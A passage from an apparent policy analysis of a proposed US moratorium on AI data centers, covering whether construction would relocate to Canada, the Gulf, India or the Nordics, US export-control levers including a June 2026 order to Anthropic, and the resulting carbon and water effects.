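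Finland and Norway have small grids by American standards. Finland uses about 83 terawatt-hours a year, so a one-gigawatt data center running at full capacity would add about a tenth. Norway exported about 18 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, enough for two such data centers. But that surplus is spread across a long country with few strong transmission lines between north and south, and several European neighbors count on buying it.

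Norwegians are already arguing about who should get the country's electricity. In 2023 the ammunition maker Nammo complained that a data center for TikTok had used up the spare electricity near its factory while Nammo was trying to expand production for Ukraine. In 2025 the government said it would temporarily ban new data centers that mine cryptocurrency, because they use a lot of power and bring few jobs. An AI company would be more welcome than a Bitcoin miner, but a dozen displaced American campuses would compete for power with Norwegian steel, aluminum and weapons factories, and the government has shown that it is willing to choose which users get it.

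Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined have less computing power than Anthropic's site in Indiana.

### A gigawatt by the end of 2029

A three-year ban starting in January 2027 would last until the end of 2029. For each region, the table lists the largest project with an American customer and the work I expect the region to be doing by then.

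| Region | Largest project with an American customer | What holds it back | Likely work by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Meta in Alberta: 970 MW, later 1,800 (under construction) | Full grid allocation, turbine queue | Inference, and gigawatt-scale training at one site |
| Latin America | OpenAI in Argentina: up to 500 MW (letter of intent) | Finance, power lines, water disputes | Inference |
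| India | Google in Visakhapatnam: planned to reach about 1 GW | Power lines, land | Inference, with training possible late in the period |
| Malaysia, Japan and South Korea | SoftBank and OpenAI in Sakai: 150 MW | Grid queues, small sites | Inference |
| Finland and Norway | Microsoft and OpenAI near Narvik: 230 MW, later 520 | Small national grids | Inference, and training across linked sites |

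Only Canada has a gigawatt site under construction that could open in time, and it belongs to Meta. OpenAI or Anthropic could use it only if Meta rented it to them. Otherwise, a lab that wanted its own gigawatt would start in Alberta without a grid connection or a turbine.

If a ban also stopped companies from replacing chips, the training site with the most computing power in the world could be a roughly one-gigawatt site in Alberta, no bigger than the ones American companies were building in 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment, but it could not upgrade its chips. Meta's first phase in Alberta would have about 840 megawatts for computing, because cooling adds about 15 percent to the chips' power needs. Chips that did one and a half times as much work per watt as those in Memphis would make up the difference, and the chips on sale in 2029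 will probably do better than that.

Finland and Norway could together host gigawatt-scale training by 2029 if Microsoft and other companies expanded several sites of 200 to 500 megawatts instead of looking for one grid connection big enough for a gigawatt. Microsoft has capacity in Narvik and Helsinki, which are about 600 miles apart, a little less than the distance between the data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta that it has linked to work on a single training job. The largest site could do the pre-training, and the others could run the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning. No company has announced such a plan.

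## Could Washington stop American companies from building abroad?

Almost every AI data center planned in Canada, the Gulf or northern Europe would run on chips that American companies design, so Washington has some power over them. It now uses this power mainly to keep chips from China, and an American company can ship chips to Canada, Finland or India without a license. The Moratorium Act would cut off chip exports to nearly every country on its first day. But it would not stop American labs from renting chips that are already abroad, which is the quickest way for them to move work abroad.

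### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and many reach foreign data centers without ever entering the United States. American export law still covers them through the foreign direct product rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024) explains that these rules cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant that depends on them. Nvidia uses American design software and TSMC's factories use American machines, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Canada is subject to American law just as one shipped from Texas is.

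Only some of these shipments need a license. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for advanced chips going almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A later administration could therefore try to bring back worldwide licensing without a new law, although companies would probably sue.

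At the end of 2026, the need for a license depends on both the destination and the buyer:

| Destination | American buyer | Local buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Finland, Norway | No license | No license |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No license, if the exporter reports the shipment | License |
| United Arab Emirates | No license for eight named companies | No license for government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42 |
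| Saudi Arabia and others on BIS's lists of riskier countries | License | License |
| China | License | License |

The lists of riskier countries cover places that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, or are under an American arms embargo. Bahrain, where Iranian attacks put Amazon's data centers out of action, was on the lists in January 2025, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies with headquarters or a parent in China need a license wherever they operate. Officials used to presume they would refuse licenses for China, but since January 2026 they have considered applications for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

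The UAE gained easier access to advanced chips in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as companies that can receive them there without a license. Anthropic is not on the list and would have to apply, with a decision due within 30 days. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies by then or get a new approval. So the main buyers in the UAE, unlike those in Saudi Arabia, no longer need Washington's permission for each large shipment. This doesn't change the estimate of how little the Gulf could replace by the end of 2028, because that estimate depends on building times.

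A company that left the United States because of a ban would find these rules easy to follow. In Malaysia or Brazil, it would even have an advantage over local builders, who need a license for the same chips.

### The November rule on Chinese customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them from a data center in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia while it was unclear which rules applied.

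The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which need only about 1.1 megawatts. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work among linked sites. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

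The rule also covers data centers that start serving Chinese companies after their chips arrive. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable, so a court may have to decide how far American law governs a foreign company's use of chips it already owns.

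The rule may make leakage easier for American labs. If operators in Malaysia drop their Chinese customers, American labs that need foreign chips for inference could use the freed capacity. The rule would also be a model for a law aimed at American customers, since BIS is now regulating who uses a foreign data center as well as who buys the chips.

### Section 4 of the Moratorium Act

The export ban in section 4 of the Moratorium Act would go much further. From the date of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" sending computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would cover hardware for use in an AI data center, or for training or running AI models at scale.

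A country's laws would be compared with those described in section 3, which would require government approval of AI products before release, a share of AI's gains for workers, and strict conditions on new data centers. The country would not have to halt construction. If it passed all of these laws before Congress did, it could keep building with American chips while American sites remained unfinished. A country that halted construction without passing the laws would get no American chips, even for its existing data centers.

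On the first day, probably no country would qualify:

- Canada's data center principles are voluntary, and Alberta's Bill 42 overlaps with only some of the conditions in section 3. Neither requires approval of AI products before release or shares the gains from AI with workers. Unless Meta had already imported the chips for its Alberta campus, it would have a one-gigawatt building with nothing to put in it.
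- The UAE has no comparable approval system, and it does not allow trade unions, while the bill requires data centers to create union jobs. The act would override the license-free access that BIS granted in July, so Stargate UAE could keep running the chips it had but could not add more.
- Japan passed a law on AI in 2025 that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no fines. SoftBank could not send new American chips to its site in Sakai, although Japan is one of Washington's closest allies.

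Noor described the export ban as covering countries without such protections, "including China" (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The ban would change less for China than for Canada or Japan, because American controls already keep the best chips out of China. China also requires companies to register public AI chatbots with regulators before release, so it comes closer to the bill's standard than Canada does on that one condition.

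If officials enforced section 4 fully, the leakage rate would be negative. According to customs data, about 72 percent of new AI compute goes to the United States, 10 percent to China and 18 percent elsewhere. If the construction ban stopped the American share and the export ban stopped the 18 percent, while China built as before, construction abroad would fall by 18 units for a cut of 72 at home, a leakage rate of −25 percent. The export ban would prevent relocation, but it would also stop data centers that foreign companies would have built for their own countries.

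Several details of the bill would cause trouble. It defines hardware as semiconductors, integrated circuits and "products containing integrated circuits". Read literally, that includes a gas turbine's electronic controls if the turbine is for an AI data center. The 20-megawatt threshold appears in a definition that applies only to section 3, so it is unclear whether section 4 would cover a small hospital data center that runs AI models. The November rule lets some shipments already on their way arrive, but section 4 has no such provision and no end date. If Congress passed the required laws and ended the construction ban, exports to countries without similar laws would still be illegal, which would give American sites a large advantage over foreign ones.

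### What the export ban would leave open

Section 4 does not require anyone to switch off chips that are already abroad. About 2.9 million H100 equivalents were running outside the United States and China at the end of 2025, and there will be many more by the time a ban could pass. Owners could keep using these chips but could not send them to another country without comparable laws, and the ban on "in-country transfer" would stop owners from selling them to another AI company in the same country. While Congress debated the bill, companies could also ship as many chips as foreign sites could hold.

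American labs could rent those chips too. Section 4 covers only hardware, and a lab in San Francisco that uses a data center in Norway is buying a service. Labs could therefore still legally rent chips abroad to free American ones for training, although the supply abroad would stop growing. The San Francisco lab would have to send a copy of its model to Norway, but the general rules would not require a license for that, because BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights in November.

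It is less clear how much foreign hardware section 4 would cover. It probably covers Nvidia chips from Taiwan, because the bill borrows its definitions of export and reexport from the law that BIS enforces. It might not cover a data storage system that a Korean company makes from Korean parts. The largest gap is chips that a Chinese company designs and makes, although Huawei makes so few that countries under the embargo could at first replace only a small part of the American chips they lost. Over five or ten years, an embargo that included Japan, South Korea and Europe would give some of the world's most capable chip engineers a strong reason to do without American technology.

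Export controls are already hard to enforce. *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Nvidia processors have ended up in China despite the law against selling them there. Under section 4, BIS would have to watch for smuggling into almost every country and decide whether servers shipped for "cloud services" were really for AI.

But if section 4 fails, it would most likely be because a government does not apply it as written. The bill does not define "comparable" or say who decides, so the Secretary of Commerce could find that Canadian and Japanese laws are close enough, and would face enormous pressure to do so. Companies could not send new chips abroad or put them in new American buildings, and perhaps not in old ones either, so Nvidia would have almost nobody to sell its best products to. Allies could also retaliate, since chip factories cannot work without Dutch machines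 and Japanese chemicals.

### Trump's "tremendous tax"

President Trump wants data centers to stay in the United States for the opposite reason. He wants as many as possible built there. At a press conference on November 20, 2026, he said that companies could build abroad, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." He argued that China would otherwise take the data centers, and said the administration would not allow one proposed for Finland (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

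Trump did not say how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start, and he had not yet told officials about the idea. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to act or use existing powers. No order, bill or Treasury proposal appears to have followed by early December. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so Congress could not tax chips as they left the country, but it could tax companies' foreign data centers or the income from them. Without Congress, Trump's most obvious tool is the export license. BIS could require one for any American company's foreign site and then refuse it.

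The size of the tax needed depends on whether companies can build at home. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data center is worth about $10 billion to its owner in the United States and at least $9.45 billion in Finland. Without a construction ban, a small tax would keep most projects that could go to either country at home, because the American site is already worth slightly more.

Under a ban, the company would choose between building in Finland and waiting to build in the United States. If it expected a two-year wait, its American project would be worth about $8.9 billion today, so the tax would have to cost the company at least $550 million per site to make waiting the better choice. For a three-year wait, the tax would have to cost about $1.05 billion. If the company expected the ban never to end, a tax would keep it from building abroad only by taking nearly the whole value of the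 site. A tax designed to keep data centers at home while construction is legal could therefore do very little under a ban.

A tax on building data centers abroad would also miss companies that rent them. At Narvik, for example, Microsoft only rents capacity from Nscale and Aker. If Congress taxed American owners of foreign data centers, more American companies would rent instead. If it taxed all the foreign capacity that American companies use, it would also tax data centers they use for reasons unrelated to avoiding American rules. Companies often need local sites for reliability, for fast replies and to obey laws that keep data in a country, as Ina Fried notes in Bragg's article.

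### The June order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government showed that it can quickly affect the use of AI in other countries. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend exports of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Officials feared that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could use the models and that someone could use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, MeriTalk reported.

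According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer, Americans included, to be sure of complying. It did so that night, but its older models stayed available.

The order worked abroad because Anthropic is an American company and controls its models. It applied to a customer in Toronto whether the chips were in Indiana or in Canada. Washington could likewise order American labs not to run their newest models in foreign data centers. That would close the largest gap in section 4, because foreign chips are useless to a lab that isn't allowed to run its models on them.

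The legal basis for such orders is uncertain. According to Wiley, BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it. In his letter, Lutnick treated that kind of access as something export controls could stop. Anthropic complied within hours, before a court could consider the question.

An order like this would be hard to use against relocation for long. The actual order covered two models from one company, yet it cut off American customers and drew criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). A permanent order to every lab would disrupt far more business. Gloster, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, warned that blunt restrictions push workarounds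 "into less transparent channels". Washington also could not give orders to a foreign lab or recall a model that anyone can download.

The episode may already make foreign investors more careful. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, argues that the American "off switch" is now an investment risk for provinces betting on data centers. A Canadian pension fund that pays for a building in Nova Scotia needs its American tenant to be allowed to use it. Fear of a shutoff would slightly reduce leakage, and it would also give Canada and Europe a reason to support their own labs, which Washington would find harder to control.

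### Conditions on American operators

Congress could also regulate the American companies that run foreign data centers. International law allows a government to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 uses this principle to make American technology companies hand over data in response to a valid American legal demand, even if the data are stored on a foreign server.

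*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far this power extends by searching news articles, government announcements and industry reports for data center projects outside the United States. The search found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the figures were 27 percent and 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of total investment. Chinese companies operated 6 percent of the AI projects, which accounted for almost none of the AI investment, though China reports less about its data centers.

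Richardson and colleagues combined these results with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. American companies run 48 percent of the rest, so Washington could regulate 76 percent of the total, based on either the site's location or its operator. The share is probably higher for AI alone. If 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States and American companies operate 56 percent of what is outside both the United States and China, the total is about 82 percent.

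These numbers are rough. Data centers making up 36 percent of the value had no identified operator, and American companies ran about 75 percent of the rest by value. The study also used investment as a proxy for computing power. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before companies announced Stargate UAE, Humain's projects or Meta's Alberta campus. In newer projects, local companies such as G42 and Humain often own or run the site and rent it to American companies, so the share with American operators could have fallen since.

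With this power, Congress could make American operators report how much computing each foreign site provides, or bar them from adding AI capacity abroad during a construction ban. Unlike section 4, this would cover chips that had already left the country. It would also spare data centers that foreign companies build for themselves, so Washington could stop Microsoft from moving to Japan without imposing an embargo on the country.

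A ban on American companies building abroad would fail if foreign operators took their place. If Congress barred Amazon from expanding in Europe, a lab could rent from Nscale or Amsterdam-based Nebius instead. Congress would also have to limit American labs' use of foreign compute, whoever provides it, and apply the rules to foreign subsidiaries, as the embargo on Cuba does. Labs might then consider moving their headquarters abroad, but they would have to take their researchers and investors with them, and models they had developed in the United States could still fall under export controls.

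Host governments could resist too. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim to a data center does not guarantee control of it, and that Washington would probably have to negotiate with the host countries. Canada could pass a law forbidding companies there to obey American limits on data center capacity, though it could hardly force Microsoft to expand in Quebec.

### A charge on imported compute

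Europe deals with carbon leakage partly by charging for the carbon in imports. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertilizer have had to pay for the emissions from making them, at a price based on the one European factories pay. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. In the modeling studies described earlier, such a charge cut average leakage from 14 to 6 percent.

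A similar American charge would fall on AI services that run on chips located abroad and are sold to users in the United States. No government appears to have tried one, but it would have some advantages over an export ban. It would apply to foreign-owned data centers, Chinese chips and chips already abroad, and it would not require another country's cooperation.

Setting the rate would be difficult because a ban, unlike Europe's system, doesn't set a price that domestic companies pay and importers can be charged. The charge would have to remove the extra profit that foreign builders make from the shortage, which could be very large. In the earlier example of a total ban, the world would add 20 gigawatts a year without the ban, 15 of them in the United States, and a 1 percent rise in price cuts demand by 1 percent. To keep foreign construction at its original 5 gigawatts, buyers would have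 to pay four times the old price, and the charge would have to take three-quarters of what they pay.

Measuring the imports would be harder still. A chatbot's reply arrives as a few kilobytes of text, with nothing to show which chips produced it, so the government would depend on companies' records and on auditors who could visit foreign sites. The United States also promised in its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico not to put customs duties on digital products sent electronically, so Congress might have to design the charge as a domestic tax.

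The charge would fail mainly because labs could change which data centers serve which customers. Suppose a lab uses 30 units of American compute for training and 70 for inference, and half of its users are abroad. It could rent 35 units in Finland and Malaysia, serve its foreign users from there and use the 35 freed American units for training. No American would be using foreign compute, so the lab would owe nothing, yet its training compute would have grown from 30 units to 65. To prevent this, Congress would have to charge American labs for all the foreign compute they use, whoever the customers are. That would amount to the condition on customers already discussed.

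### An agreement among host countries

Carbon leakage shrinks as more countries adopt the same policy, and fewer data centers should likewise move abroad if other countries also limit them. No international agreement to do so exists. Countries could agree to a shared cap on new AI capacity, or agree not to approve any site above a certain size while the American ban lasted.

The agreement would need to include the countries that most want the business. Europe 2031 counted nearly 24 gigawatts of announced projects in six countries, with about 15 gigawatts in Canada, India, South Korea and Brazil and 8.5 in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If the first four joined but the Gulf states did not, over a third of that capacity would be in countries still free to expand. Each new member would also make staying out more profitable, because the price of compute would rise and blocked companies would have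 fewer places to build.

Washington has an advantage that climate negotiators lack. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so the United States could refuse chips to countries that did not join. Section 4 tries to use this advantage, but its terms are too demanding. A government willing to pause gigawatt campuses for two years may not want to rewrite its labor law or give every town a veto. An export ban that exempted countries that adopted the same construction limits would be much easier to accept and to check. Inspectors can spot a gigawatt campus in satellite images and trace its power lines, though small sites can easily escape a ban, as the hidden Chinese Bitcoin mines show.

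The United States has also been an unreliable partner on chips. It issued worldwide licensing rules in January 2025 and abandoned them in May. A country that turned away billions of dollars in construction would want assurance that the next president would not lift the American ban and invite the same companies home, and an ordinary act of Congress could not provide it.

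## What would relocation do to the environmental case for a ban?

If Washington cannot or will not stop companies from building abroad, some of the blocked data centers will run in other countries instead. How much that weakens the environmental case for a ban depends on the kind of harm. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from Texas or India. But higher electricity bills, dirty air, water shortages and noise mostly affect people who live near a data center or share its grid.

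### When a ban would raise world emissions

A data center's emissions from electricity are the kilowatt-hours it uses times their carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a ban blocks American data centers that would have used *E* kilowatt-hours a year at carbon intensity *H*. Emissions at home fall by *E·H*. If the leakage rate is *L*, data centers abroad use an extra *L·E* kilowatt-hours at carbon intensity *A*, and emissions there rise by *L·E·A*. World emissions go up only if the rise is larger than the fall:

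L·E·A > E·H, which simplifies to L > H ÷ A

A ban raises world emissions only if the leakage rate is higher than US carbon intensity divided by carbon intensity abroad.

A one-gigawatt data center running at 80 percent of full power uses about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that electricity emits 2.8 million metric tons of carbon dioxide at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 4.9 million at 700 grams, and 0.7 million at 100 grams. If electricity emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 700 abroad, the break-even leakage rate is 400 ÷ 700, or 57 percent, meaning that a ban would raise world emissions if more than 57 percent of the blocked capacity were built abroad instead. For example, if a ban blocked ten of these data centers and companies built four extra ones abroad, world emissions would fall by 8.4 million tons a year. If they built eight, emissions would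 rise by 11.2 million tons. If electricity abroad emitted only 100 grams, the break-even rate would be 400 percent, so emissions would fall even if all ten moved.

Counting emissions from making the servers raises the break-even rate a little. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) cites life cycle assessments in which server manufacturing causes 20 to 30 percent of a data center's emissions over 15 years. If the share is 25 percent for an American site, manufacturing adds about 133 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour in both countries, and the break-even rate rises from 57 to 64 percent. This increase applies only if factories make fewer servers when fewer data centers are built.

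### Carbon intensity by country

American electricity is cleaner than the world average. *United States of America*, a profile by the energy think tank Ember, gives emissions of 384 grams per kilowatt-hour for the United States in 2025 and 458 for the world. The IEA puts the world average at 435, partly because it counts only carbon dioxide, while Ember includes other greenhouse gases. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, a study of computing in developing countries by Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), includes Ember's figures for three other countries. The Canadian figure comes from LowCarbonPower's *Electricity in Canada in 2025/2026* and covers the year to August 2026.

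| Place | Grams per kilowatt-hour | One gigawatt at 80% use, million tons a year | Break-even leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 670 | 4.7 | 57% |
| United Arab Emirates | 468 | 3.3 | 82% |
| World average | 458 | 3.2 | 84% |
| United States | 384 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Canada | 132 | 0.9 | 291% |
| Sweden | 20 | 0.1 | about 1,900% |

Norway's grid is about as clean as Sweden's, because nearly all its power comes from dams and wind farms.

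The earlier estimate of leakage over the first four years of a ban was 13 to 35 percent, well below every rate in the table. At 35 percent, electricity abroad would need a carbon intensity of about 1,100 grams per kilowatt-hour to cancel the savings at home, roughly that of an old coal plant. By these averages, a ban would cut world emissions in its first years wherever the displaced data centers went.

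The destination would matter more if leakage were much higher, as it could be if chipmakers kept producing at full speed. At 81 percent leakage, the higher of the two earlier results for a total ban, world emissions would rise if all the relocated capacity went to India and stay about the same if it all went to the UAE. If half went to Canada and a quarter each to India and the UAE, the average carbon intensity would be about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, and even complete leakage would not raise emissions.

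Foreign grids are also getting cleaner, which raises the break-even rates over time. The IEA expects the world average to fall to 360 grams by 2030. In the UAE, gas's share of electricity fell from 97 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2024 as nuclear and solar power grew, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026).

### Why the averages mislead

National averages may not describe the power that data centers use, even in the United States. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average of 545 grams per kilowatt-hour for 403 sites, compared with 370 for the country in 2023. It assumes that each site draws on every power plant in its grid region in proportion to the plant's output. If the estimate were right, the break-even rate would be 81 percent for India and above 100 percent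 for the UAE.

But 545 grams is hard to reconcile with the study's own fuel mix, which attributes about 15 percent of the data centers' electricity to coal and 38 percent to gas. American coal plants emit roughly 1,050 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants roughly 435, so that mix should produce about 325 grams, slightly below the national average. The true figure is probably much closer to that average.

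A ban would change emissions only by changing which power plants run and which ones companies build. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) explains that anyone deciding whether to move computing between regions should use the marginal emissions rate, which is the carbon intensity of whichever power plant responds to the extra demand. On a grid with plenty of hydropower, the dams may already be producing all they can, so a gas plant may supply a new data center.

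The marginal rate is hard to measure for something as large as an AI campus. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) examined one-gigawatt changes in data center demand on PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, and found that the usual marginal signal was wrong in 60 to 83 percent of hours. Over several years, the rate also depends on which plants utilities build or retire because of the new demand, which nobody can measure directly.

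Many new American sites would burn gas on their own land, as SpaceXAI does in Southaven. An efficient gas plant emits about 350 to 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the small turbines that companies install in a hurry emit 500 or more. A company that moved from a site like that to one on the UAE grid might not raise its emissions.

Gas would also power many of the foreign replacements. The 7,500-megawatt plant planned for Wonder Valley in Alberta would emit over 25 million tons of greenhouse gases, apparently each year, according to the Council of Canadians. Even if the plant ran at full power all year, it would emit about 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost the same as the American average and nearly three times the Canadian one. If displaced companies burned gas in Alberta, the break-even rate would be close to 100 percent instead of 291 percent.

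The UAE's clean power is also growing, but Climate Action Tracker's *Policies & action* says the country is still investing in new fossil fuel infrastructure, so gas plants might supply much of the extra power for a larger Stargate campus. India could be the worst case. According to Ember, its wind and solar output grew by about 75 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than its electricity demand did, so a new data center would use power that could otherwise have replaced coal. If coal plants supply the extra power, at about 1,000 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the break-even leakage rate falls to around 40 percent, only a little above the highest leakage estimate for the first four years.

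A data center that uses clean power may also leave less of it for others. If a one-gigawatt data center in Norway used 7 terawatt-hours a year that the country would otherwise have exported, its neighbors would have to replace that power. Replacing it with gas plants that emit 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour would raise emissions by 2.8 million tons a year, while an estimate based on Norway's average emissions rate would show almost no increase. Fossil-fuel plants likewise made up the difference in Yunnan when Bitcoin miners arrived and left.

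Europe's carbon market is a partial safeguard. When a German gas plant runs more, it uses up permits that other companies would have bought, so as long as the cap limits what companies emit, the extra emissions should lead to cuts elsewhere in the market. Most American states have no such cap, but New York and several other northeastern states cap emissions from their power plants. If a data center in Quebec used power meant for New York, cuts elsewhere in that market could offset the extra emissions. There would be no such offset for a data center in Manitoba that used power meant for Minnesota.

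Green electricity contracts do not settle the question either. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes that renewable energy certificates do not necessarily reduce marginal emissions. In a simulation in *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026), a large cloud company's outsourced work had lower emissions on paper in one case than in another, but the whole system emitted 1,363 tons in both. A contract helps if it pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

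### Does moving abroad always raise emissions, or never?

Introl's *The Data Center Moratorium Is Self-Defeating Policy*, a blog post by a company that sells data center services, says that every megawatt pushed overseas by a moratorium causes 30 to 50 percent more carbon emissions. Its own table does not support this. The table gives each region's carbon intensity and its power usage effectiveness, the total power a site draws divided by the power its computers use. Multiplying the two gives the emissions per kilowatt-hour of computing:

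| Region | Power usage effectiveness | Grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity | Grams per kilowatt-hour of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3 | 380 | 494 |
| Western Europe | 1.35 | 280 | 378 |
| Middle East | 1.8–2.2 | 520 | 936–1,144 |

By these figures, moving to Western Europe would cut emissions by 23 percent, and moving to the Middle East would roughly double them. The Middle Eastern figures are too pessimistic for a new AI site. The ratio for Stargate UAE's first phase should be about 1.18. The post leaves out Canada and the Nordic countries, and it considers only sites that would move, not those that would never be built.

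But some evidence suggests relocation could cut emissions. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) modeled the cheapest locations for the world's new data centers in 2030, subject to limits on power, water, land and network delay. Compared with building near existing hubs and expanding the local power supply, relocation in their model cuts yearly emissions from new data centers by 38 percent, from 185 to 115 million tons, after counting the electricity used to send data. Nearly half of the relocated capacity comes from the United States, and moving American capacity to Canada saves 54 million tons.

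The model holds total computing constant, which is equivalent to 100 percent leakage. It suggests that a ban could cut emissions even if every blocked data center reopened abroad. But most of the reduction from a US ban comes from Canada's grid being more than 60 percent cleaner, so much of it would disappear if companies burned gas in Alberta. The model also assumes companies can build wherever it is cheapest, but Alberta's grid allocation for data centers is already full.

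Even in the model, clean sites run short. Canada's share of the relocated capacity drops from 47 percent if AI grows slowly to 29 percent if it grows quickly. Some European projects then go to the Middle East, and shifting capacity from Europe to North Africa raises emissions by 17 million tons a year. Room can run out quickly, as in Denmark, where the grid operator paused new large connections when about 14 gigawatts of data center projects were waiting, twice the country's peak demand, according to Tech Brew.

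Cold air and hydropower therefore make it more likely that a move would cut emissions, but they do not make it harmless. The first data center in a country with surplus clean power might add very little carbon, but later ones would probably need a gas plant or use power that another country would have bought.

### Water

Water use depends even more on location than carbon does. According to *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026), the choice of location can cut an AI data center's carbon emissions by up to 49 percent or raise them by up to 90 percent. It can cut water use by about 52 percent or raise it by more than 350 percent.

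Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which uses 1.8 to 3 liters for each kilowatt-hour of computing, according to Syed and colleagues. A gigawatt of computing at 80 percent use would therefore need 13 to 21 billion liters a year. The average person in the UAE uses more than 500 liters a day, so 21 billion liters would supply about 115,000 people there. Immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a liquid that carries heat away, would cut water use by about 98 percent, to what roughly 2,000 people use.

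Two of the main candidate countries are short of water. On an index of water stress that runs to 5, the UAE scores 4.82 and India 3.05. Conditions vary a lot within India, where 43 percent of districts and other local areas are under extremely high stress. A cool climate doesn't guarantee plentiful water. The Council of Canadians cites research that found especially high water risk near data centers in Alberta and Saskatchewan.

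Syed and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in the UAE, where desalination supplies 42 percent of drinking water. More data centers need more desalinated water, and producing it takes more energy and causes more emissions. This effect exists, but it is small with modern desalination plants, which use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter. Producing 21 million cubic meters would take about 0.07 terawatt-hours, or 1 percent of what the data center uses. Older plants that boil seawater use several times as much energy.

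A data center that needs little water for cooling can still consume a lot through the power plants that supply it. The Council of Canadians estimates that a 1,000-megawatt gas plant in Alberta would use between 0.8 and 5.6 billion liters a year, including the water needed to extract the gas, which is as much as 12,000 to 79,000 Albertans use. Syed and colleagues report that India's data centers consumed about 150 billion liters in 2024. That is more than 11 liters per kilowatt-hour even if all 1.5 gigawatts of the country's data center capacity ran at full power all year. Cooling alone would not use that much, so the total probably includes water used by power plants.

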